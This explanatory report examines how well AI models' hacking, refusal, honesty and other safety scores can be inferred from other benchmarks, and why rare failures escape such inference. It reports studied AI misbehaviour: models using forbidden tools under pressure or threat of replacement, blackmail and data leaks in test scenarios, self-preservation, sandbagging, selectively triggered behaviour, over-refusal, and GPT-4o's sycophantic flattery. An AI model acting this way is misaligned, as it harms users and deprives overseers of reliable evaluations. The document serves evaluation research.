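A model can also score low because the testers did not give it enough time, tools or attempts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research in which GPT-5.3 Codex had a hacking time horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and 10.5 hours with ten million. A score matrix could therefore contain either figure for the same model.

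AISI limits its hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones, and says that this limit understates what the models can do. Recent models gain the most from larger token budgets, so a trend fitted to results under the limit will underestimate the newest models more than it underestimated earlier ones.

The number of attempts matters just as much. In the hacking results that Epoch AI collected, most benchmarks count only the first attempt, but OpenAI's capture-the-flag score counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 12. A method that treats 20% and 93% as comparable scores will estimate a large difference in ability where there is none.

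### Ruling out weak models and clearing strong ones

Inference works best for models far below the level of concern. On a hacking benchmark that follows Epoch AI's formula with a slope of 0.1, a model 30 points below the benchmark's difficulty should score about 5%. If the estimate of its capability is off by five points in either direction, the prediction still falls between 3% and 8%. For a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the same error could move the prediction from 50% to anywhere between 38% and 62%.

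Developers can also use inferred scores as a warning to prepare more demanding tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company's framework that starts with public benchmarks such as WMDP and Cybench, then adds in-depth evaluations, including attacks on secured targets in a safe environment. An inferred score, or a forecast like the one Pimpale and colleagues made for Cybench, could be available even before the public benchmarks are run. If the warning is wrong, the developer has only run a test it did not need.

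Some developers compare a new model with those already available instead of with a fixed limit. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that its model performed no better than three similar open models on biology and chemistry tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concluded that its model adds no material biological-weapons capability beyond what open-weight models already provide. Both developers ran dangerous-capability tests on their own models before making the comparison. If a developer only inferred its model's scores, errors in the inference would make the comparison less certain, and it would be least reliable for a model close to the best open ones.

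The case for inference is much weaker when the aim is to show that a leading model is below a danger threshold. Few models in the table are as capable as a leading model, and many of the results that could improve the estimate are private. AISI's first trends report drew on tests of more than 30 models but presented only aggregated results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. For its cyber index, Epoch AI had to read some of AISI's scores off published charts. It also had to leave out Mythos Preview's three complete successes in ten attempts at one simulated network, because AISI gave no average score for that test.

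Versions of a model that share a name can differ in capability. Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better. An estimate based on the early version's scores would have been too low for the later one.

Specialised training makes this problem worse. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from further training. Epoch AI accepts that a highly specialised model can have a low general score and still be very capable in its own field. If a developer gave a middling model extra training in virology, its mathematics and programming scores might hardly change. An estimate based on those scores could then put the model well below a danger threshold that it had already crossed.

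## Inferring refusal, honesty and other safety behaviour

General capability should predict refusal or honesty less well than it predicts knowledge of biology, because developers choose how their models behave. Several studies have measured how weakly capability predicts these behaviours. Others have tested whether results on one safety test predict results on another. Such predictions work best when both tests reward the same behaviour and score it in a similar way.

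### Which safety tests follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made an early, broad comparison of safety scores with capability scores. They worried that a developer could train a larger model, see its safety scores rise, and present the increase as progress on safety.

They standardised the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and used the first principal component, which explained about 71% of the variance, as a capability score. They reversed safety scores where necessary so that a higher number always meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation between each safety benchmark and the capability score.

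| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
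| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge linked to weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability.

A strong correlation helps inference whether it is positive or negative. A strong positive one is a drawback only for a developer who wants to show progress on safety, because a larger model would have raised the score anyway. If the correlation is *r*, the best straight-line prediction has a typical error √(1 − *r*²) times that of guessing the average for every model. A correlation of 0.82 therefore cuts the error by 43%, one of −0.67 by 26%, and one of 0.33 by only 6%. These figures are approximate, because the formula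 applies to ordinary correlations and the study used rank correlations.

Most of the strong positive correlations come from tests of knowledge. A model can score well on ETHICS by knowing which acts people consider wrong, whereas the sycophancy test measures what the model does when a user wants a particular answer. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without measurement. Even within one benchmark, the social bias test BBQ, the correlation with capability is 0.77 when a passage contains the answer to a question about two people, but −0.37 when the passage leaves the answer open and the model should avoid guessing from a stereotype.

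The scoring formula can matter as much as the questions. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways on the same benchmark. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error. If a model is right with probability *p* at a given level of confidence, that term is *p*(1 − *p*). A model with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy has no calibration error, and neither does one with 90% confidence and 90% accuracy. But the extra term is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, so the more accurate model gets a lower, and therefore better, Brier score.

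These correlations are old, and developers have changed how they train models to refuse since 2024, so even the signs of the correlations may be different today. The models tested included both Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 70 billion, and such a wide range tends to produce stronger correlations than a comparison of leading models would.

### Capable models and safe choices

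More recent studies observe how models behave as agents. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) places 12 models in simulated workplaces and gives them two tools for the same job. The instructions forbid one tool and explain the harm it would cause. The permitted tool always returns an error. The model then receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, for example about a deadline, financial losses or its own replacement. It fails the scenario if it uses the forbidden tool even once.

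The failure rate ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its correlation with the models' Chatbot Arena ratings was about 0.10. Sehwag and colleagues describe this as a correlation with safety in one place and with failure in another, but a correlation that small would barely help predict either. However, with only 12 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6.

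A model's knowledge of the rules was no better a predictor of its behaviour. When the researchers asked whether the forbidden tool was allowed, the models correctly answered no in more than 99% of scenarios, so a written test of the policy would have given all 12 models nearly the same score.

Weak models can also look safe because they fail to do anything. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that operate a smartphone, using 700 moments when the next tap matters. In one, the user has asked for a song that requires a paid subscription. It is safe to ask the user before paying and unsafe to subscribe without asking. A model may also do neither, for instance by tapping an irrelevant part of the screen.

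| Model | Success on ordinary phone tasks | Safe action | Unsafe action | Neither | Safe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |

AutoGLM 9B avoided the unsafe action about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but mostly because it did nothing relevant. When the researchers removed the screenshots from several models' input, unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, because a model that cannot see the screen can rarely carry out the unsafe action. Anyone who used such results to infer a stronger model's safety would underestimate the harm.

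Across the eight models, success on ordinary tasks had a correlation of 0.91 with taking any relevant action, but only 0.24 with choosing the safe action when the model did act. This gap depends heavily on AutoGLM 9B, which is much weaker than the other models. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.79 and 0.71, so capability may predict safe choices better than the 0.24 figure implies. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 are almost equally good at ordinary tasks, but when they acted, they chose the safe action 88.0% and 31.4% of the time, respectively.

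Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, found a stronger link between general capability and behaviour. They rated 24 models from 1 to 5 on 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of human control. For the 19 models with a score on Epoch AI's capability index, that score had a correlation of 0.72 with the overall behaviour rating. Predicting a model's rating from its capability score would cut the error by about 31% compared with guessing the average rating.

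Part of this link may reflect differences between companies. Closed models averaged 4.05 and open ones 3.41, and versions of Claude and GPT took the top five places. The companies with the most money may spend it on both capability and safety training. That would produce a correlation across companies even if each company's more capable models were no safer than its others. Mistral's results fit this explanation, since its Large 3 model scored 2.92, the lowest of all 24 and below the smaller Medium 3.1 (3.16) and Small 3.2 (3.05).

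In at least one case, more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 models' combined scores on two knowledge tests with their choices in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. The combined score had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding these acts.

The BenchPress matrix has too little safety data to show whether safety scores can be inferred from other evaluations. Its one safety column, OLMES, correlates most strongly with a programming test, at 0.62. Even if chance has not inflated that correlation, predicting OLMES from the programming test would still leave 78% of the error of guessing the average OLMES score.

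### Three factors in eight safety tests

Results on other safety tests might predict a missing safety result better than capability does. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with more than 5,000 prompts. They used an item response model to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results.

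One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers chose three factors. A single factor fitted badly, which suggests that safety is not a single trait.

| Factor | Benchmark | Prompts | How answers are marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Harmful requests | Language model |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests | Language model trained for marking |
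| Refusal strictness | AHB | Harmful requests in unusual styles | Language model |
| Refusal strictness, reversed | OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless requests that look harmful | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Questions that invite misconceptions | Similarity to reference answers |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Harmful requests | Search for set phrases |
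| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Health requests | Search for set phrases |

Refusal strictness is how readily a model turns down requests. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, so knowing one would cut the error in predicting the other by about 54%. OR-Bench-Hard tests for over-refusal, or turning down harmless requests, and gives credit for answering. Its correlations with the other two benchmarks were between −0.67 and −0.77.

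Refusing more readily raises a model's score on the refusal test and lowers its score on the over-refusal test. Suppose two models are about equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but a developer has trained one to be stricter. The lenient model refuses 60% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, so it scores 60 on the refusal test and 90 on the over-refusal test. The strict model refuses 94% of the harmful requests and 50% of the harmless ones, so it scores 94 and 50.

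The strong negative correlations suggest that models differ more in how strict they are than in how well they tell the requests apart. Models that were better at telling them apart would score higher on both tests, so if that were the main difference, the correlation would be positive.

Averaging the two tests hides this difference, giving the lenient model 75 and the strict one 72. Combining scores that move in opposite directions also makes an overall safety score harder to estimate from a little data. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, 25 well-chosen prompts reproduced the ranking of new models with a correlation of 0.79. After they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that all three rose with strictness, the correlation was 0.96.

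Truthfulness and refusal strictness had a correlation of only 0.01, so knowing that a model refuses harmful requests gives almost no information about whether it repeats misconceptions. Some pairs of tests are negatively correlated, such as AHB and TruthfulQA (−0.56).

The third factor, contextual harm, is less certain. It correlated at 0.65 with refusal strictness, and some of the checks by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues supported only two factors. They are confident only that there are at least two, and they describe the factor names as summaries of which benchmarks go together.

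The last column of the table also shows that the factors follow the scoring method more closely than the subject, so some of what looks like a separate kind of safety may come from the scorer. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer consist of harmful requests, like HarmBench, but neither belongs to the refusal factor. AdvBench groups with the other benchmark that is scored by searching for set phrases. Do-Not-Answer groups with TruthfulQA, and according to the study's description, these are the only two benchmarks that use neither phrase-matching nor a language model as judge.

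### Why other studies find one factor

Petrova and Burden found a single factor behind their 37 behaviours. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second only 7.8%. About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, with an average of 0.54. They suggest that testing a few well-chosen behaviours could replace testing them all, and that a general score might predict behaviours nobody has tested.

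Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, also found one main factor. They gave 61 model configurations harmful requests in ten languages, covering 18 kinds of harm from theft to weapons, and had GPT-5.2 judge the answers. In a factor analysis, the largest factor was 7.37 times the size of the next. They take this to mean that models refuse different kinds of harm through a shared mechanism.

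This second result fits the three-factor study quite well, because all the requests test refusal. A model that refuses to help with theft will usually refuse to help with weapons too. The data contain no test of over-refusal or truthfulness, so those factors could not have appeared.

The choice of behaviours also helps to explain Petrova and Burden's result. Among the five benchmarks of harmful requests that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, the average correlation was 0.57, close to Petrova and Burden's 0.54. Across all eight benchmarks it was only 0.10, because over-refusal scores tend to fall as the others rise and truthfulness is largely independent of them. Petrova and Burden tested a much wider range of behaviours than refusal, but 36 of the 37 rose with the general factor and none moved strongly against the rest, unlike over-refusal.

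The two studies also use "honesty" in different senses. TruthfulQA tests whether an answer is factually correct. Petrova and Burden's scenarios test, for example, whether a model sticks to a valid criticism of a business plan when the user claims to be an expert. A model could know the facts and still give in to the user, or it could stick to a false claim.

Petrova and Burden's sample was also too small to reveal minor factors. Their parallel analysis counted the largest component only if it explained more than about 14% of the variance, and they held later components to the same threshold. They would therefore have missed a factor like contextual harm, which added 8 percentage points in the larger study. They acknowledge that 24 models is a small sample for 37 behaviours and that the factor structure may not be stable.

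Zhang and colleagues' 61 configurations came from only 16 underlying models, most of them run at several settings for the randomness of their output. Configurations of the same model are not independent. They tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts, which makes a shared pattern look stronger. On a second collection of prompts, the largest factor was only 3.31 times the next largest. The researchers had required a ratio of at least 3 and call this result borderline.

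A single factor can still be useful for inference. When Zhang and colleagues left out every result in one language and predicted those results from the other languages, their method ranked a safe answer above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time. When the method had some results in every language, it did so 94.0% of the time.

General rules about languages were much less reliable. Earlier research had found that models are less safe in languages with little training data, but 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English. The Grok models from xAI gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones, so anyone relying on that finding would have wrongly expected them to be safer in English.

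The general factor is also only weakly related to some of the behaviours that matter most. In Petrova and Burden's study, resistance to self-preservation, meaning a model's attempts to avoid shutdown or replacement, had a loading of −0.11, which is too close to zero for a model's overall score to help predict it. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, had a loading of 0.23. Nearly every model scored close to the maximum on it, so there was little variation to explain.

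### How much the scorer matters

A shared judge can create a correlation between unrelated behaviours. Suppose the true scores on two behaviours are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 1 across models. The judge adds a bonus for writing style, and each model gets the same bonus on both tests. If the bonuses have a variance of 0.5 across models, each set of marks has a total variance of 1.5, of which 0.5 is shared. The correlation between the marks is 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33.

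The bonuses would need a variance of about 1.17, more than that of the real differences between models, to produce Petrova and Burden's average correlation of 0.54 in this way. Bias that large seems unlikely. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, had a correlation of 0.84 with the average ratings of people who read 50 of the conversations. But the people and the judge rarely agreed on which specific faults a model had shown, so the overall marks may be more trustworthy than the marks for any single behaviour.

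The most direct evidence on scorers comes from Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They separated each of five benchmarks of harmful requests into its prompts and its scorer, which includes the judge model, its instructions and the threshold for calling an answer unsafe. They paired every set of prompts with every scorer, giving 25 combinations, and tested 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers marked that same answer.

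The results for one set of prompts, ForbiddenQuestions, show how far the scorers can differ:

| Scorer | What it looks for | Answers marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | About 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A serious breach of policy | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | About 12% |

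Two people could estimate 12% and 97% for the same empty cell and both be right, if they had different scorers in mind. A score matrix with one column for "unsafe answers" would mix the two scorers' figures.

Across all the combinations, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with typical standard deviations of 15.5 and 9.9 points respectively. The difference held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive rather than conclusive.

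If a scorer is harsher on every model by the same amount, the ranking and the correlations don't change, so the difference is easy to correct for. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore also compared rankings, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it marked nearly everything unsafe. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same places. Models in the middle moved much more, and one that its makers had trained further for finance moved across nine of the 13 ranks. An inferred score may therefore be good enough to identify a very unsafe model but too unreliable to choose between two models in the middle of the ranking.

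The researchers then checked whether benchmarks rank models similarly on particular kinds of harm. If fraud scores measure a tendency to help with fraud, the fraud rankings from two benchmarks should be similar, and more similar than the rankings for fraud and, say, privacy within one benchmark. Only four of the ten kinds of harm passed this test. Rankings were similar across benchmarks for concrete harms such as fraud and adult content, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate. For those subjects, a result from one benchmark is poor evidence of the result on the same subject in another.

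Some scorers also give inconsistent marks. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated the same questions to the same services, the marks on Do-Not-Answer changed for a median of 2.8% of prompts. On TruthfulQA, 25% of the marks changed, because the scorer measures similarity to reference answers and small changes in wording can move an answer across the threshold. These changes may partly cancel out in a model's total score, but they limit how well any method can predict the mark on a single answer.

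Changing the test conditions can change the results even when the tasks and scorer stay the same. Before any pressure messages in PropensityBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool in 3.7% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4 in 3.6%. After all the messages, Gemini used it in 77.8% and Claude in 12.2%. Across all 12 models, the published scores give a rank correlation of 0.64 between the two conditions, so results without pressure are some guide to results under pressure, but they would not have predicted the gap between these two models.

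Renaming the tool had a similar effect. When the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning about its consequences, the failure rate of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's barely changed, from 77.8% to 78.6%. Using the same correction for the new name on both models would therefore have been badly wrong for at least one of them.

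### A trade-off that disappeared

The study by Wang, Han and colleagues is mainly an audit of whether four agent-safety benchmarks can replace one another. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and judges which are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

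When Wang and colleagues compared 18 models, they found almost no correlation (+0.02) between how well a model recognised harmless records in R-Judge and how well it did on AgentHarm. In the audit's earlier comparison of seven models, the rank correlation was −0.64, meaning that models that were good at recognising harmless records tended to do worse on AgentHarm. This apparent trade-off would have been easy to explain, for instance by supposing that a model that rates records as less dangerous also rates its own tasks as less dangerous.

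The seven-model result was weak evidence. Two unrelated rankings of seven models have a correlation of at least 0.64, positive or negative, about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues also drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, and a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

If two tests are unrelated, the standard error of their correlation across *n* models is 1 / √(*n* − 1). About two thirds of chance correlations fall within one standard error of zero, and about 95% fall within two.

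| Number of models | Standard error | Study of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.41 | First comparison in the audit |
| 8 | 0.38 | Tang and colleagues |
| 12 | 0.30 | Sehwag and colleagues |
| 18 | 0.24 | Larger comparison in the audit |
| 24 | 0.21 | Petrova and Burden |
| 134 | 0.09 | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues |

Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 101 models. Few safety tests have results for that many, and a developer considering a new test may have results for fewer than ten.

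The formula also assumes that the models are independent, but models from the same company often share training data and methods. The 18 models in the audit came from only eight organisations. Removing one organisation at a time produced correlations from −0.22 to +0.39, so the value of +0.02 does not prove that the two tests are unrelated.

Two other correlations in the audit shrank as models were added. The correlation between knowledge and recognising harmless records fell from 0.85 on the first nine models to 0.16 on 20. The correlation between R-Judge scores and avoiding blackmail or leaks fell from 0.41 on 18 models to 0.23 on 25. Researchers are more likely to notice and pursue a correlation that happens to be large, so early estimates tend to be exaggerated.

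More models would not fix a misleading score. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that marks every record unsafe catches all of them, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct, so its F1 is

2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. The apparent link with capability also depends on the choice of score. MMLU, which measures knowledge, correlated at 0.76 with F1 but only 0.16 with the share of harmless records that a model recognised. Capability is therefore a fairly good predictor of F1 but a very poor one of the other R-Judge score, although both are calculated from the same answers.

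Scores on the three benchmarks with results for all 18 models were only weakly related. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22, and parallel analysis did not support even one shared factor. AgentDojo had results for only five models, too few for the audit to establish whether its scores match those from InjecAgent, the other benchmark that tests how models handle hidden instructions.

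The most promising link was between AgentHarm and a separate test of forbidden requests worded to get round models' safeguards. Both measure whether a model goes along with a harmful request. After the researchers adjusted for knowledge, the correlation was 0.72 across 19 models. When they allowed for similarities between models from the same developer, the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. At the lower end, using one test to predict the other would remove less than 2% of the error left after adjusting for knowledge, and at the upper end it would remove about 76%.

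## Why rare failures escape the inference

Estimates based on other scores tend to miss two kinds of rare failure. In the first, a model does badly on a test that similar models pass, and running the test once would reveal the problem. In the second, a model fails so seldom that even a full test would probably miss the failure, although some of the model's millions of users would eventually run into it.

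### A test that the factors leave out

Suppose a table has 100 benchmarks, each standardised to a variance of 1. Two factors reproduce the scores on 99 of them exactly. The last benchmark tests whether models leak private data, and its scores are unrelated to the others. The two factors then explain 99% of the variance in the table but none of the variance in the privacy scores.

The best estimate for a missing privacy score is the average of the known ones. If that average is 90, a model that would score 50 and a model that would score 95 both get an estimate of 90. These errors would barely affect the results of a held-out test, because only about one hidden score in 100 would come from the privacy test, and the median error would be zero.

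### What the completion theorems assume

Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, proved that a computer can recover most low-rank tables exactly from a fairly small random sample of their entries. They also described a table that no method can reliably recover, one that is all zeros except for a single 1. Its rank is 1, the lowest possible for a table that isn't all zeros, so low rank alone doesn't make a table recoverable. Someone who sees a random 90% of the entries has a 10% chance of seeing only zeros. In that case, the lowest-rank table that fits the sample is all zeros, so their method would fill every gap with 0.

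A table of safety failures could be all zeros except for a 1 where one model fails one test. The May BenchPress matrix has scores in only 23.3% of its cells, so a failure in a random cell would have a 77% chance of being in an empty one.

The theorem excludes such tables by requiring incoherence, which means that each factor must be spread over many rows and many columns. For a table with one factor and *n* models, the coherence of the rows is

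coherence = *n* × (largest squared factor value)

after scaling the factor values so that their squares add up to 1. If 100 models have factor values of equal size, each square is 0.01 and the coherence is 1, the minimum. If one model has the only non-zero value, the coherence is 100, the maximum. The number of entries the theorem requires rises with coherence. At the maximum, it requires more entries than a large table contains, so it guarantees nothing.

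In a second example from Candès and Recht, one row has its own pattern and all the others are zero. The zero rows give no information about the unusual one, so a method needs to see nearly every entry in it. Real score tables are less extreme because most models share a strong general factor. But the guarantee covers only what models share, not a flaw peculiar to one model. Similarly, Zeng and Papailiopoulos write that BenchPress can't reliably predict scores for a model with no close neighbour in the matrix.

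### How penalties and medians favour the typical model

BenchPress's penalty on large factor values pulls its estimates towards the typical model. With one factor and fixed loadings, the penalty multiplies a model's factor value by

Σv² / (Σv² + 0.1)

where the v values are the factor's loadings on the tests that the model has taken. Suppose every relevant test has a loading of 0.3. If the model has taken 30 of them, the multiplier is 2.7 / 2.8, or 0.96, and the penalty hardly matters. If it has taken one, the multiplier is 0.09 / 0.19, or 0.47, and the penalty removes more than half of what that test revealed. If it has taken none, the factor value is zero, so the method treats the model as typical because it has no evidence either way.

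Partly discounting a single odd score usually makes the estimates more accurate, because such a score is often due to luck or a fault in the test. It makes them less accurate when the model really is unusual.

The standard measures of error hide rare failures. Suppose a method predicts refusal scores for 100 models and is wrong by 3 points for 99 of them and by 60 points for the last. The median error is 3 points, and the average is only 3.6. 90% prediction intervals have the same weakness, since the unusual model can be among the 10% of models they miss.

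The OLMES safety tests show that the median error can be small even when the tests are only weakly related. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the safety scores from their best match, the programming test, which had a correlation of only 0.62. The median error was 5.8 points, not far above BenchPress's overall 4.6. Such a weak match improves little on guessing the average, so the average must already have been close for most models, but it would not be close for a model with unusually poor safety.

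### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, because the updated model was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI thought this could be a safety problem, for example for users' mental health.

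The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on subjects such as mathematics, programming and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. People who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no release test tracked sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the users' reactions outweighed the testers' doubts.

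The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Nobody had tried to infer a sycophancy score for the update, but an estimate would probably have been reassuring because the known results were good. The user ratings might even have made the estimate less accurate. OpenAI notes that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, so a more sycophantic model could have earned higher ratings. The only warning came from testers' impressions, which a table of scores would not include.

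The failure was common enough for OpenAI to notice within days, so a test for sycophancy would probably have caught it. OpenAI later said it was adding such tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when other measurements look good.

### Equally knowledgeable models that behave differently

More recent results include models whose behaviour differs sharply from what their capability would suggest. Wang and colleagues extended their comparison of knowledge and behaviour from 21 models to 40, using the fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding these acts weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 (95% interval −0.54 to 0.22). At −0.16, using knowledge to predict behaviour would reduce the error by only about 1%.

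Three of the models scored about 0.8 for knowledge, but their safety scores were 0.99 for OpenAI's o3-mini, 0.70 for xAI's Grok 4.3 and 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3. An estimate based on knowledge scores alone would be the same for all three. An estimate of 0.70 would be right for Grok 4.3 but 0.51 too high for DeepSeek-V3.

Knowing which organisation made a model might help the inference, because safety varied widely between organisations. But the audit could compare models within only six organisations, with four to eight models from each, and it matched them only on knowledge.

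Good results on other safety tests may not help much either. *DeepSight* (2026) compared 14 models on severe risks such as deception, and none came first on more than two measures. This fits the earlier finding that refusal and truthfulness are separate factors. However, the best model on one measure could still be above average on the others.

### Finding unusual scores after a test

Some statistical methods look for exceptions to the shared pattern. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, split a table into two parts:

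table = X + E

X has low rank and contains the shared pattern. E contains the exceptions and is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. The method chooses the split that minimises the total size of X's components plus λ times the sum of the absolute values in E, where λ sets how readily the method treats a score as an exception.

If most models follow a pattern that predicts 70 for one cell and the measured score is 10, the method can put 70 in X and −60 in E. If the cell is empty, there is no score to match, and any non-zero entry in E would only add to the total. The method therefore puts zero in E, and the estimate remains 70.

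*Low-Rank Modeling and Its Applications in Image Analysis* (2014) explains that the guarantee also requires X to be incoherent and the exceptions to be few and randomly placed. Safety failures may not be randomly placed, because a developer's training method can give all its models the same flaw.

Item response models allow a similar check on individual answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a person-fit statistic, which measures how surprising an AI model's pattern of right and wrong answers is for its estimated ability. The fit can be poor even when the total score looks normal.

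To test this, they instructed some models to be extremely cautious on every question in an evaluation, and others to be extremely cautious only for one kind of harm or only when a certain phrase appeared. The check caught most of the selectively cautious models but missed most of those that were cautious throughout. They explain in their summary that a model that becomes more cautious on every question looks like an ordinary model with a different ability.

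The researchers caught most of these remaining cases by comparing the model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate for the same model. They also compared answers from a company's service with answers they had saved, and could usually tell when the service was running a different model from the one it advertised. Neither comparison is possible for a new model, because it has no earlier estimate or saved answers.

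The person-fit check is set to flag 10% of ordinary models. If one model in 100 is hiding something and the check catches it, it will also flag about ten honest models, so a flag is mainly a reason to investigate. The experiments used models that followed a written instruction, and a model trained to behave differently under evaluation might be harder to catch.

All these checks compare a model's actual results with what the pattern predicts. An inferred score can therefore help reveal an unusual model, but only after somebody runs the test.

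### Failures too rare for a test

Even when a test is run, it can miss a very rare failure. If a model fails independently with probability *p* on each trial, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3 / *n*, the highest failure rate consistent with *n* straight passes at 95% confidence. A model with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

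| Trials without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 98% chance of completing 200 trials without a failure, but it will fail about 100 times in a million uses. Test sets can be too small to reveal such failures. AdvBench, for example, has only 520 prompts. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 trials per model typically produce no failures, and that a count of zero does not give a failure rate.

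A score matrix can't show how often a model fails when failures are rare. Two models that fail 0.01% and 0.5% of the time would score 99.99% and 99.5%, a difference far smaller than BenchPress's median error. Even a perfect prediction of the test result would leave the same uncertainty about rare failures as running the test.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a clean result should lower an evaluator's odds that a model has a given failure rate rather than half that rate. After 520 trials without a failure, those odds should fall to 7% of their earlier value if the higher rate is 1%, but only to 77% if it is 0.1% and to 97% if it is 0.01%.

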